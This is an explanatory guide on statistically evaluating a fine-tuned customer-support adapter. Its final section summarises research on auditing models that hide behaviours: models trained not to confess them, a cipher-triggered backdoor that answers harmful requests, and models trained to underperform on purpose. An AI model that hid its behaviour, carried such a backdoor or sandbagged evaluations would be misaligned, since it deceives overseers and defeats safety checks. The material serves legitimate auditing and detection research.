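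The edit has to contradict something the model has learned. *FIDES* (2026) kept a question only if the edited passage clearly contradicted the original answer and the model had given that answer without any document. The most common reason for rejecting a candidate (38% of rejections) was that the model hadn't learned the original fact well enough. For an adapter, the best candidates are facts that the adapted model stated correctly in the leakage test and the base model did not. The shop should change every mention of the fact on the page, so that the page doesn't give "45 days" in one paragraph and "a month" in another.

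*SI-FACT* (2025) measures the share of answers that follow the document and the share that follow the model's memory. Suppose a shop has extended its return period from 30 days to 45 and tests the model on 100 questions, supplying pages that give the new period.

| Answer | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days, from the document | 95 | 82 |
| 30 days, from the old chats | 1 | 14 |
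| Anything else | 4 | 4 |

The base model never saw the old chats, so its single "30" is a guess. The extra 13 answers come from the adapter. The shop should look for training replies that state the old period without a matching policy in the prompt. If the "anything else" count had risen instead, the adapter would have made the model worse at reading documents without having stored the old figure.

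The base model matters here because models often rely on memory even without an adapter. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse when a document contradicted what the model knew, even on tasks that required answers from the document. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, by about 31 points when the contradiction was implausible. The shop should therefore use believable changes, such as 45 days rather than 900, and try more than one size of change.

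Exact matching is the safest way to score these answers. If a page says that EU law gives buyers 21 days, a judge model may mark "21" as wrong because the real figure is 14. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines such failures, in which a judge's knowledge conflicts with the reference answer.

### Whether a difference is more than chance

Suppose the shop asks both models the same 400 unanswerable questions, all of which they should decline. The base model answers 60 and the adapted model answers 92. Because the questions are the same, the shop can compare the two models' responses to each one.

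| | Adapted model declined | Adapted model answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model declined** | 294 | 46 |
| **Base model answered** | 14 | 46 |

The models behaved alike on 340 questions, which say nothing about which model is better. On the other 60, the adapted model did worse 46 times and better 14 times. If training had made no difference, the split should have been close to 30 and 30. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

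χ² = (46 − 14)² / (46 + 14) = 17.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 17.1 is strong evidence that the adapted model answers more of these questions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. For the example here, it gives 16.0. When few questions change, an exact calculation is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish model with Llama, treats each changed item as a coin toss. In our example, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 14 would occur by chance about four times in 100,000.

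The adapted model answered 8 percentage points more of the questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 12. The test doesn't show whether an effect of that size is large enough to matter. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the shop.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing, which means comparing models question by question, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much it helps. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. On a test of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over many answers.

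For many tests, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is close to

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is one model's score and N is the number of questions. For 400 questions and a base rate of 15%, that is 1.8 points, so the shop could detect a difference of about 3.5 points. With 100 questions, the difference would have to be about 7 points. The shop can use this formula to choose the size of each test before writing it.

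Asking each of the 400 questions five times and averaging the results reduces the prediction noise, but the sample is still 400 questions, not 2,000. Ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten independent questions either. Making 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the shop should confirm any surprising result with new questions.

### Several training runs

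McNemar's test covers only one trained adapter. The result may differ if the shop retrains with a different random seed, which changes the adapter's starting values and often the order of the examples. Sadasivan reports that damping selected attention heads in a small model seemed to produce an improvement, but it disappeared when the experiment was repeated with another seed.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures this by training several models with the same settings and different seeds, and taking the standard deviation of their scores. According to the paper, this takes too much compute for large models trained from scratch. Adapters need little enough that the shop can train three or more. Suppose three adapters answer 92, 71 and 64 of the 400 unanswerable questions, compared with 60 for the base model. The average increase is about 16 questions, half the first adapter's increase of 32.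 If the shop deploys the adapter with the best score, it should test that adapter again on new questions, because part of its lead may be luck.

### After the base model changes

When the shop moves to a new base model, it has to train a new adapter and repeat the whole plan, with a new list of known facts and new abstention labels. It can reuse the swapped documents and invented product names, but should check that the names are still unused. The new model may follow the fifth condition's prompt so well that the shop no longer needs an adapter.

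Smaller changes, such as running the model at lower numerical precision, rewriting the system prompt or replacing the search software, can also alter the assistant's answers. After such a change, a short version of each test, perhaps 100 questions, would catch large differences, and the shop could run the full set if the results changed.

### Models that describe their own training

All of these tests look for faults the shop has already thought of. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues propose finding others by training a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe, in plain language, what its training taught it.

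They first fine-tuned almost 700 models from shared base models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known behaviour. One model played down fire risks, for example, and another mentioned tidal pools in every answer. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across many of these models. If M is the base model, Δ_i is the frozen adapter that causes behaviour i, and A is the introspection adapter, training maximises

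log p(y | x) under the combined model M + Δ_i + A

where x is a question such as whether the model has any unusual habits, and y is a true description of behaviour i. The same A has to work with every Δ_i, so it can't simply learn one answer. A further stage of preference training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The researchers tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to confess them. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. When asked directly, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

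The method also found signs of an attack that ordinary checks of training data could miss. Nine models had learnt to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. Software condensed the models' self-reports into five guesses, which included the missing refusals 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. None of the reports mentioned the cipher. In another test, the adapter brought out 16 of a model's 52 trained habits, compared with two without it. It never brought out the hidden goal that all the habits served.

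False reports are the introspection adapter's main weakness. When it was applied to two UK AI Security Institute models trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of their responses described some form of deliberate underperformance. But so did 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models without that training. Even for the two models trained to underperform, the details were usually wrong, because the descriptions copied the format of the adapter's training examples. When the adapter was applied to the unmodified base model, many of the reported behaviours were also made up from that training set.

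A shop using this method would therefore need the same controls as in its other tests. If the assistant claims in 16 answers out of 100 that it gives refunds to angry customers too readily, the shop can conclude little until it knows how often the base model and an unrelated adapter claim the same thing. A claim that is much more common with the support adapter is worth testing directly, with pairs of refund requests that differ only in the customer's mood.

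The ability to describe learned behaviour seems to need little adapter capacity. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers, which suggests the information was already in the model. Building the training set takes the most work, because each base model needs its own collection of fine-tuned models. Shenoy and colleagues have released their adapters, so a shop that uses the same version of Llama could try one without building a training set. They tested descriptions of behaviour rather than recall of training text, so the shop would still have to search for leaked facts and copied passages itself.
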